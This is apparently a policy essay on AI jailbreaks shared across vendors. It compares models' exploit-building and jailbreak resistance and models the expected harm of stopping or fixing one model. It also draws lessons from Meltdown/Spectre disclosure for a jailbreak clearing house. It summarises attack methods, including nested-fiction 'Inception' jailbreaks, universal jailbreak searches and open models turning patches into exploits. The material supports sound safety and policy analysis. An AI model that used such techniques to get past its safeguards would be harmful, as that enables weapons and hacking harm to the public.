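Even the comparison with Mythos Preview depends on the task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for several models on two hacking benchmarks. In ExploitBench, a model gets a vulnerable version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that repairs it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark covers 41 vulnerabilities and gives credit for 16 levels of control over the program. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hacking puzzles. CAISI switched off the vendors' outer safeguards, such as classifiers,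 to measure what the models could do.

| Model | Building exploits (ExploitBench) | Solving puzzles (CTF-Archive) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview's lead of more than 16 points in building exploits is far larger than the margin of error, while GPT-5.5's small lead on the puzzles could be chance. Exploit-building is closer to what the officials feared, so they had some reason to treat Anthropic's strongest models as a separate case on that skill. This supports their argument about what the safeguards hold back, but it does not show that Amazon's technique made that skill available.

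Comparisons like these go out of date within months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, again with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July, never solved it. A regulator that assumed in summer that the leading models were interchangeable would have had to revise that assumption by December.

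### The same attacks on many vendors' models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration that attack text developed on open-weight models could also work on other companies' commercial chatbots. Researchers have since run identical attacks on many vendors' products, which can show how evenly a weakness is spread.

The most detailed of these comparisons is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. The researchers tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and assembled them into 1,000 random combinations. An experienced tester put together another 500. They tried these on up to 360 harmful requests about five kinds of threat (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber),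 dropping combinations that did badly in early rounds. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests about at least one kind of threat.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 among the random combinations, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert's combinations raised the counts to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, but still produced none for the other two. The paper estimates that an attacker searching at random would spend about $58 to find one for Grok, $278 for Gemini, and at least $14,000 for either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 200 times the figure for Grok.

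The zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. UK AISI did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, though its testers had inside information and could develop their attacks as they went. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's answers because these cost too much to run at this scale. Their automatic graders also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, which is below the threshold. So Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably share the general weakness, but attackers must work much harder to exploit it.

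Cisco found a similar spread when it ran the same attacks on 15 models. With a single message, the success rate ranged from 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.91% for the weakest model. Over several turns, it ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. Cisco sells security products and benefits when customers worry about chatbots, but that gives it no clear reason to exaggerate the differences between vendors.

Government testers found an even wider gap in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow hostile instructions planted in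 their working material. The announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates", so the department had a message to promote, but presentation is unlikely to explain a gap of 86 percentage points.

A vendor's nationality is a poor guide to how well its models resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 30 openly malicious hacking requests and 30 public jailbreaks. Even under the most effective jailbreak, the model refused most of the requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits as an agent without saying that the purpose was malicious.

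A vendor's place in the ranking also depends on the attack. In Cisco's tests, Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast did more than 54 percentage points worse in longer conversations, while three Amazon models did better. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compares 30 published attacks on ten models. Attacks on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had an average success rate of only 9.13%, and half of them never worked, but one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%. An average would hide gaps like these, which are the kind a regulator hears about in a report like Amazon's.

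How well a model resists jailbreaks also depends on the subject of the request. UK AISI's Davies said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful topics. He attributed the difference to the vendor's decision to invest in protecting that one area. A vendor can therefore be ahead of its rivals on biology and behind them on hacking, so a single ranking of companies would be a poor basis for an order about either.

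Settings can matter as much as the choice of vendor. Longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded almost 45 percentage points less often with its reasoning mode on, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Two customers of the same company may therefore have very different exposure, and an order that names only the model could fail to account for the difference.

Models said to share a flaw usually have the same kind of weakness, but they are often not equally exposed. Their safeguards also seem to differ more than their abilities. In July, F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, found that recent flagship models had average performance scores between about 38% and 53%, while their scores on its security index ranged from about 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. Hacking ability varies more than general performance, as the ExploitBench scores show, but a regulator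 would still make serious mistakes if it compared vendors only by how capable their models are.

### What stopping one model removes

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this unevenness matters. Suppose a model's potential harm is the chance of getting past its safeguards multiplied by the capability behind them, and that attackers always use the available model with the most potential harm.

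Suppose vendor A's model has a capability of 60 and an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past its safeguards. Multiplying the two gives an available harm of 30. Vendor B's model has a capability of 50 and a 20% chance of a bypass, so its available harm is 10. If the government stops A, attackers move to B, and the available harm falls by 20, from 30 to 10.

Now suppose A has better safeguards, with a 17.5% chance of a bypass. A's figure is then 10.5, and B's is still 10. Stopping A removes only 0.5, even though the government has correctly picked the worst model on the market.

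The government could also have vendors fix the flaw. Assume that a fix cuts the chance of a bypass by 90%.

| Action | Harm left if A is 30 and B is 10 | Harm left if A is 10.5 and B is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 10.5 |
| Stop A | 10 | 10 |
| Fix A | 10 | 10 |
| Fix both | 3 | 1.05 |
| Stop both | 0 | 0 |

Fixing A reduces harm as much as stopping it in both cases, because attackers use B once A is safer than B. Fixing A also lets ordinary customers keep the product. But stopping A is faster, since a repair can take weeks and A stays dangerous in the meantime. A weak repair would also leave more harm than stopping A. In the first case, a repair that only halved the chance of a bypass would leave A at 15, still the worst model on the market.

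In the second case, fixing both models reduces the risk far more than any action against A alone. This is the strongest practical reason to involve every vendor, and it doesn't depend on fairness to A. But the calculation also supports starting with one model when its figure is well above the others. In the first case, acting against A alone removes 20 of the 27 points that fixing both would remove.

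The June dispute was partly about which of these cases applied. A's figure would be high if the officials were right, and close to B's if Anthropic was. Using a single capability figure for each model hides this disagreement, because a narrow jailbreak may unlock only a small part of what the model can do. The right figure for Fable 5 is the capability that Amazon's technique could unlock, and nobody has published a measurement of that on hard tasks.

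The chance of a bypass also depends on the attacker. If a skilled team can get past either vendor's safeguards 90% of the time, the figures are 54 for A and 45 for B, so the more capable model is the greater danger. For a beginner with a 1% chance against A and a 40% chance against B, the figures are 0.6 and 20, so stopping A does nothing. A government worried about foreign intelligence services, the concern raised in Lutnick's letter, has more reason to look at capability, while one worried about amateurs should start with the vendor whose safeguards are weakest.

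### The floor that no order lowers

Attackers can also use open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies of these models or improve the safeguards on them. Anyone with the files can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A competent user therefore has a close to 100% chance of getting past the safeguards, and can then use nearly all of the model's capability to cause harm.

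A downloadable model sets a minimum for the remaining risk in the calculation. The following table adds a downloadable model that gives attackers either 6 or 20 to the first case, where A is 30 and B is 10.

| Action | No open-weight model | Floor of 6 | Floor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Stop A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Fix A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Fix both | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Stop both | 0 | 6 | 20 |

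With a floor of 6, withdrawing both hosted models is no better than fixing them. With a floor of 20, an order against B adds nothing, and action against A removes 10 instead of 20. In the other case, where A is at 10.5, attackers would already prefer the downloadable model, so no order against either vendor would help.

A much weaker model can be more useful to an attacker if it lacks safeguards. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2, which lacks them, scored 21.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. If harm were proportional to the score, an attacker would do better with GPT-5.5 only if the chance of getting past its safeguards were above about 53%. For Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2%, the threshold would be about 37%. Harm probably rises faster than the score, because defenders are least prepared for the hardest exploits. If harm rose with the square of the score, the threshold for Mythos Preview would fall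 to about 14%. The risk from a weaker model without safeguards is therefore important, but officials can't read its size directly from a benchmark.

How long a hosted model stays above the floor set by open-weight models depends on how far they lag behind. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the long simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI thought its tests slightly understated what open-weight models can do, because it had not tuned its setup to get the most out of them. It also warned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would match the large advances of April 2026.

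In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability. The estimate is at the high end of UK AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap had widened. For general ability, Epoch AI found a shorter lag, averaging four months since January 2026. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 put China's best models about eight months behind America's, but it compared countries rather than open and closed models.

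On these estimates, an order that keeps a new hacking ability from attackers delays them by about half a year. That delay could help a lot if defenders use it to repair their systems, but it would help little if officials spent most of it negotiating with one vendor while another offered the same ability.

By autumn, stopping one vendor's model would still have left attackers with fairly capable alternatives. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 per attack, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Faster delivery of updates would prevent this, but an order against an American vendor would not.

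In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. He was probably right about Amazon's examples, since Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, but he overstated how closely these models matched Mythos at hacking in general. In CAISI's tests a few weeks later, the best open-weight model got well under half of Mythos Preview's score at building exploits, and Mythos 5 was newer than Mythos Preview.

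### Where the calculation could mislead

Attackers probably won't always switch to the next-worst model when one is stopped. Timm and colleagues write that terrorists and other malicious users "could potentially shop around" for a model that helps them, which is plausible, but they did not study what real attackers do. Switching can require a new account, a different jailbreak and changes to the attacker's software. Some people will give up, and others won't know which model is weakest.

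Even modest friction changes the result. Suppose A is at 10.5 and B at 10, and 30% of attackers give up when A goes offline. The other 70% get 10 each from B, so the average across all attackers falls to 7. That is a drop of 3.5, seven times the drop when everyone switches. The case for acting on one model is therefore stronger than it looks when everyone is assumed to switch, especially against casual attackers, who are the most likely to give up.

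An order against one vendor could increase harm if it drives attackers to a vendor with weaker monitoring, or to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. OpenAI says it has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across a user's conversations, which no single exchange would reveal. A vendor with such systems may catch an attacker after the first successful jailbreak, while another vendor may notice nothing. A complete risk calculation would therefore include the chance that the vendor catches the attacker as well as the chance that a jailbreak succeeds.

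The calculation also leaves out the harm that defenders could no longer prevent with a withdrawn model. OpenAI's testing suggests that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. If that is true of the withdrawn model, and its users were preventing more than 0.5 points of harm, stopping it in the evenly matched case would leave the public worse off. Stricter filters also hinder defenders, but less than a withdrawal does.

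Attackers can get part of an attack from one vendor's model and the rest from another's, or use several accounts at once. Two models that each offer 10 may together offer more than 10, so stopping either one could remove more than the calculation suggests.

### Measurements that would settle the point

Officials would learn most from trying the reported technique on every leading vendor's product as customers get it, with all its safeguards on. They should let equally skilled testers adapt the technique to each model, since a prompt written for Fable 5 may fail on GPT-5.5 for trivial reasons. They also need to repeat each attempt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that when researchers ran each prompt ten times, the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from complete failure to complete success. Repeated attempts would make both Armbruster's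 comparison and Amazon's original finding more informative.

The testers should also record whether they had to trick each model or it simply answered. A count of jailbreaks for one model can mislead on its own. The bounty programme 0DIN found that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, far fewer than the 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and the 130 that worked on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut 0DIN's testing short, so the true number for Fable 5 may be higher.

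To find out which capabilities the jailbreak unlocks, testers would then need tasks that weaker models fail, as in the experiment thezvi proposed. They could run each task on the jailbroken Fable 5, on Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and on the best open-weight model with good supporting software. If the jailbroken Fable 5 did about as well as the open-weight model, a routine fix would be enough. If it came close to Mythos 5 and no rival model did, the officials' decision to start with Anthropic would look much better.

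Nobody can measure in a laboratory whether attackers switch to another vendor's model, but vendors have some of the data. They could check whether accounts that one company bans for misuse soon appear at another, if they found a lawful way to compare records. The June suspension was a small natural experiment. OpenAI and Google could check whether attempted misuse of their models rose after 12 June and fell again when Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Any change might be small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few attackers would have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that people had used for months would be a better test.

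## How software vendors fix a shared flaw together

When rival models are about equally dangerous, fixing every model removes far more risk than acting against one. Fixing them all works only if competing companies can repair the same weakness at roughly the same time. Makers of processors, operating systems and Wi-Fi equipment have often had to attempt this, usually without a government order and with mixed results.

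### Meltdown and Spectre

A processor works much faster than the memory it reads from. Instead of waiting, it predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor throws the results away. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read very quickly. A malicious program can measure how long reads take to work out what is in the cache, and from that infer what data the discarded instructions handled.

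Meltdown uses these traces to let an ordinary program read data from the kernel, the protected core of the operating system. When a malicious program tries to read kernel data, the processor fetches the data and starts working with it before it has finished checking whether the program has permission. The processor then blocks the read, but the traces remain. *Meltdown* (2018), the paper that introduced the attack, gives a top reading speed of 503 kilobytes per second. The flaw affected mainly Intel's processors, along with IBM's Power line and some Arm designs.

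In a Spectre attack, the attacker trains the processor to make wrong predictions while it is running someone else's program. That program then briefly runs instructions it should not and leaves traces of its own secret data. A stricter permission check does not help, because the program is allowed to read its own data. Nearly all modern processors make such predictions, including those from Intel, AMD and Arm. Cloud customers were most at risk, because they share machines with strangers who could use either flaw to read their passwords or encryption keys.

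### Six months of secrecy

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, reported both problems to Intel and others in June 2017. Intel (2018) explained in a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, but this time consulted the companies working on fixes and moved the date to 9 January 2018. A core group developed the fixes first. Intel then gave certain computer makers and cloud providers the information they needed to install them, on condition that they kept it confidential until the same date.

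Preparations for the fix gave away the secret. The *Meltdown* researchers started investigating because they noticed activity around a patch called KAISER, which hides the kernel's memory from ordinary programs. Art Manion, an analyst at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), wrote in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) that public information began to appear in November 2017. By the new year, SecurityWeek reported, outside experts had worked out that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like critical processor flaws. Disclosure came on 3 January, six days early.

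Companies inside the group released their fixes quickly, some before the announcement. Those outside it had to start from scratch, and some complained, including the cloud provider DigitalOcean, according to SecurityWeek. CERT/CC and US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's response team, learned of the flaws from the public announcement. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy*, Senator John Thune, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government beforehand.

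Intel said it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, and that telling more people would have raised the risk of a leak without speeding up the fixes. But some Chinese companies knew before the US government did. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Intel's early disclosures went to a small group including Alibaba and Lenovo. Thune's committee confirmed that Huawei had also known before publication. Intel's rule was to tell whoever could help protect users. Lenovo makes computers and Alibaba runs a large cloud, so Intel told them before the Department of Homeland Security, which could not write a patch.

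### What the Senate heard

At the committee's hearing on 11 July 2018, senators agreed that the companies had told the government far too late. Thune called the delays "a big mistake". Intel declined to testify. Joyce Kim of Arm said her company had told some customers within ten days of learning of the flaws but had not told officials, because the event was unprecedented.

The senators disagreed on a remedy. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reported that Maggie Hassan wanted to look at ways to make the government's suppliers notify it promptly, while Cory Gardner preferred to use federal purchasing to demand safer products. Thune hoped for a solution "without Congress mandating" one. Six days later, he and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, sent CERT/CC a letter about the process. Federal Times' *Tech vulnerability disclosure process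 is flawed, lawmakers warn* (2018) reported that they questioned whether firms had really been ready to patch.

Manion judged the process more kindly. He thought it had been reasonably successful, because Intel, AMD and Arm cooperated despite being competitors and large service providers protected many users at once. In his view the vendors had followed accepted practice but been too secretive. In June 2017, the same month that Google reported the flaws, FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, had published guidelines for cases involving several vendors. Manion argued that existing guidance already allowed the companies to tell governments sooner. He co-chairs two FIRST groups on disclosure, so he had some reason to defend the guidance and blame how companies applied it.

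The rushed fixes caused new problems. Intel's updates made some computers unstable, and a Windows update stopped some AMD machines from starting. The first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 introduced a worse flaw than the one it repaired, letting any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer.

Even fixes that worked properly slowed computers, because the processor had to spend time clearing the traces of its guesses. Manion said that an individual might not notice, but that busy servers slowed significantly and their owners might need to buy more of them. Later fixes could slow computers even more. Fixing Retbleed, a Spectre variant made public in 2022, slowed affected Linux systems by up to 14% on AMD processors and 39% on Intel's.

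The pressure to make these repairs came from Project Zero's plan to publish, and from customers who would want to know why their supplier had no patch. That pressure got three competitors to work on one timetable, but it didn't get them to tell the government. No regulator ordered any of the repairs, set the deadline or took a processor off the market. No agency treated Intel's chips as a separate case, even though Meltdown hit Intel much harder than AMD.

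### How long to keep a secret

A longer embargo gives slow vendors time to finish their fixes, but it also gives more people more time to leak the secret. Suppose each company in the group has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any week. The chance that *n* companies keep the secret for *w* weeks is then 0.999 raised to the power *n* × *w*, and the chance of a leak is 1 minus that.

| Companies that know | Chance of a leak in 13 weeks | Chance of a leak in 26 weeks |
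|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 23% |
| 40 | 41% | 65% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and it is probably too high for ordinary flaws. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told. But he doubted that a case as big as Meltdown could stay secret through a long embargo. He advises shortening the embargo as the group grows.

Besides risking a leak, waiting leaves customers exposed to attackers who may already know about the flaw. In a hypothetical example, ten vendors have equal numbers of customers. Eight have a patch ready by week 13, and two need until week 26. The example assumes that customers install patches at once and that attackers use the flaw as soon as they learn of it.

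- If everyone publishes in week 13, the customers of two vendors are exposed for 13 weeks, which makes 26 vendor-weeks of exposure.
- If everyone waits until week 26 and attackers do not know of the flaw, the only danger is a leak. The chance is 12%, and a leak halfway through would expose two vendors' customers for 6.5 weeks. The expected exposure is 0.12 × 2 × 6.5, or about 1.6 vendor-weeks.
- If everyone waits and attackers do know, all ten vendors' customers are exposed for 13 weeks while eight finished patches sit unused. That makes 130 vendor-weeks.

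On these numbers, waiting is better if the chance that attackers already know about the flaw is below about 19%. The threshold falls if fewer vendors are late, which is why coordinators are reluctant to make everyone wait for one late vendor.

The eight fast vendors could release their patches early without explaining them, but outsiders can often find a flaw by comparing the old software with the new. This was a concern with KRACK, a set of weaknesses in Wi-Fi encryption that became public in October 2017. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, did not want to hold back a finished patch, and the researcher who had found the weaknesses let them release it quietly in August. He later regretted this, because the patch could have led others to the flaw while most Wi-Fi equipment was still vulnerable. Manion cites KRACK as an example of why coordinators sometimes tell a vendor late,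 or not at all, if its policy does not fit the embargo. OpenBSD's users might well think that unfair, since it would penalize their vendor only for releasing patches quickly.

Publishing a flaw before a patch exists helps attackers, but the prospect of publication makes vendors work faster. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, a study produced with the security company Kenna, found that attacks begin an average of 98 days earlier when working exploit code comes out before the patch. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2005) estimated that instant disclosure brought patches almost 29 days sooner. An embargo with a fixed end date is meant to keep some of that pressure on vendors without revealing the flaw to attackers right away. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, for example, warns vendors that it may publish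 45 days after first trying to contact them, whether or not they have a patch.

### Patching speed when rivals share the flaw

The main economic study of how vendors patch shared flaws, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), found that they patch these flaws faster, even though each can point out that its rivals have the same problem. The study compared flaws that affected different numbers of vendors and measured how long each vendor took to release a patch. It separated rivals, which sell in the same market, from companies in other markets that have the same flaw, and found that both affected how quickly a vendor patched.

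The same four economists had estimated the effects of these pressures in an earlier workshop paper, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005). The threat of disclosure brought patches about 24 days sooner, because a patch from any affected vendor reveals the flaw to attackers and the other vendors want to be ready. Ordinary competition, in which customers compare suppliers and punish the slow ones, brought patches about 52 days sooner. Vendors with larger sales were also faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10% of extra sales.

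*Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) studied patch times with a different dataset. According to the summary in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Sridhar, Householder and colleagues, 2021), it found that vendors patched flaws affecting several companies 1.64 times as fast as flaws affecting only one. Vendors also reacted faster under legislative pressure, which suggests that competition alone does not produce the fastest repairs.

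Even when vendors patch faster on average, they may not patch a shared flaw at the same time. In *On the Coordination of Vulnerability Fixes*, Lin, Adams and Hassan examined 39,409 flaws from 2010 to 2020 in the products of 13 large technology companies. When a flaw affected more than one company, the median gap between the first patch and the last was 35 days. The median was zero days for pairs drawn from Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and 277 days for pairs drawn from Apple, Oracle and Red Hat.

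Release schedules may explain much of this difference. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla issue security updates about once a month or more often, while Oracle issues them once a quarter. In one case, Chrome and Safari shared a flaw that Google fixed in a small update with 11 others and Apple fixed in a major release with 120 others. If schedules do explain much of the difference, many of the late vendors were following their usual routine, and a coordinator could have closed part of the gap by asking them to release the fix ahead of schedule.

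Lin and colleagues also found that vendors patched shared flaws later than others when an outside organisation had registered them. The median patch then came four days after publication, compared with two days before it for flaws in a single company's products. This is compatible with the economists' results, because Arora and colleagues measured how quickly each vendor patched, while Lin and colleagues measured patches against the publication date and against one another. Competition can make most vendors patch faster while one still lags months behind, leaving its customers exposed to a flaw that the others' patches have revealed.

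Both of the economists' pressures are probably weaker for AI. Customers want a patched processor because an unpatched one exposes them to attack. A jailbreak mostly harms other people, and customers mainly notice that a stricter model refuses more requests, so some may prefer a vendor that has not fixed the flaw. The threat of disclosure is also smaller, because outsiders cannot download a hosted model's new classifier and compare it with the old one.

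### Reporting one jailbreak to several AI vendors

The closest AI has come to a case like Spectre is the April 2025 notice from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) about two jailbreaks that worked across vendors. In the first, which its finder called Inception, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scene, then a second scene inside it where the safety rules do not apply. In the second jailbreak, the user asks the model how it should *not* answer a request, then alternates between ordinary questions and forbidden ones. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but thought the number of affected services raised the risk of an attack.

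The coordination had obvious gaps. Some vendors had 50 days' warning before publication, but one had only 17. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but gives no date for when Microsoft was told. CERT/CC recorded the status of six of the seven vendors it did contact as "unknown". The table lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although the text above it names DeepSeek as one of the services on which the technique worked. Readers could not tell from the notice which products were safe to use.

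Organisations often ignore reports of flaws in ordinary software too. In *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2023) found the same email weakness at many organisations and reported it to each. They concentrated on public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, which the law requires to respond. Organisations with a disclosure policy did better than those without, but still left half of the reports unanswered and unsolved after 90 days. AI companies have far more money and expertise than most of those organisations, so their silence in 2025 is harder to excuse.

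A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several models may not be free to report it to every vendor that needs to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after it has fixed the problem. OpenAI's covers all prompts, findings and communications. Neither agreement clearly lets a researcher warn a second company.

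These terms break with older practice in software security, where researchers kept a finding quiet for a few months at most and could share it privately with other affected companies in the meantime. Because a working jailbreak can be used to cause harm, vendors are justified in keeping the prompt from the public until there is a fix, but not in keeping it from a competitor whose model has the same flaw.

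Other companies are even harder to reach. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons but found no way to describe a jailbreak method and received no confirmation that anyone had read the report. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given only a few examples.

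Anthropic has set up a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks since the June order. It covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, not to a difference in risk. If they are right, the order against one company improved the handling of shared flaws, though only for the kind of jailbreak that got the company into trouble.

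Vendors can also warn one another directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has brokered an agreement among them to share safety information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use it heavily for jailbreaks and to publish how much they use it. Until they do, outsiders cannot know whether a vendor that fixes a jailbreak tells its rivals. The response to Meltdown is a good precedent for direct contact. A coordinator normally talks to each vendor separately, but Microsoft told Congress that a case this complicated required the companies to talk to each other through group calls and private mailing lists. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018) call this a "shared-bus" model.

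In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a tool for people outside the industry to report AI flaws. It sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process, so a researcher does not have to find the right contact at each company. The tool is at an early stage and cannot make a vendor respond.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearing house take over this work. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, after an identity check. The clearing house would grade it, then tell every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. It could also keep shared collections of jailbreak examples that vendors use to train their classifiers. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a vendor-financed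 fund, and release figures on how long each vendor took to fix the flaws in its models.

Telling governments and vendors at the same time would avoid what angered the Senate in 2018, but it would revive an objection vendors raised then. A government can be a regulator and a customer as well as a defender, and once one government knows, others will ask why they were not told. The June order makes this worry more concrete for AI companies because it came only about a day after officials heard of the jailbreak. Vendors would cooperate more readily if officials promised not to act on a report during the embargo unless someone was already using the jailbreak to do serious harm.

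The clearing house would also have to decide whether to tell foreign vendors about a flaw. The 2025 jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's service, and CERT/CC told DeepSeek on the same day as OpenAI and Google. If a future jailbreak unlocked serious hacking abilities, American officials would probably object to sending it to a Chinese company. But if the coordinator left that company out, attackers could still use its model for hacking. The senators who complained about Huawei in 2018 faced the same choice, and even Thune acknowledged that involving Huawei had perhaps been necessary.

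Manion doubts that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every multi-vendor case, and prefers a network of coordinators. Evidence on CERT/CC's workload supports his view. Sridhar and colleagues analysed data on 434,000 emails that passed through CERT/CC since 1993 and found that each additional affected vendor meant about 20% more email in a flaw's first year. People did most of this work by hand. As the number of published flaws grew, CERT/CC became more selective, and the share of them it coordinated fell from 5.8% in 2012 to 0.2% in 2019.

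AI has a simpler structure for now, because a handful of companies develop the leading models and most of them can fix a jailbreak without waiting for a supplier. Manion calls this a horizontal case. In a vertical case, one company makes the fix and many others have to pass it on. Spectre was both horizontal and vertical. Vertical fixes can be very slow to spread. Lin and colleagues cite research on npm, a large library of JavaScript components, in which half of the packages that relied on a flawed component took nearly 14 months to release a fix, although the component's own developers usually had one within a month. AI would become more vertical if thousands of companies built products on a few open-weight models, each company with its own copy and safeguards.

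### Where a jailbreak differs from a processor flaw

Engineers could tell when they had fixed Meltdown. *Fallout* (2019), a paper on a related attack, describes a consensus across universities and industry that KAISER protects against Meltdown if implemented correctly. Linux, Windows and Apple's operating system all adopted the idea, and later processors had the fix built into the hardware. A jailbreak fix, by contrast, lowers the rate at which a technique succeeds, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did, and also blocks some harmless requests. If a fix stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A coordinator therefore has to set a tolerated error rate, as Amer and colleagues advise regulators to do, and have someone measure each model against it, rather than simply ask AI vendors whether they have fixed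 the flaw.

Spectre is a closer match for jailbreaking than Meltdown is. Manion expected that fixing most flaws of this class would require newly designed processors, and warned the Senate that new attacks would keep appearing for "years and years". New attacks did keep appearing, and one of them, Retbleed, got around retpoline, one of the main defences that vendors had adopted against Spectre. Since 2018 the industry has been able to reduce the weakness but not remove it, and has fixed the variants one at a time while continuing to sell processors. This supports the view that a class of flaw nobody can eliminate is no reason to withdraw every product that has it, but the support is limited because a Spectre attack steals data from one machine at a time, while a jailbroken model could help someone make a weapon.

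Customers also have less say over a jailbreak fix than over a software patch. After Meltdown, Manion advised customers to weigh the slowdown from the updates against their own risk. He thought individuals might gain little from updating, and operators of safety-critical systems should test the updates thoroughly first. An AI vendor, by contrast, switches on a new classifier for everyone, including programmers whose harmless debugging requests it blocks.

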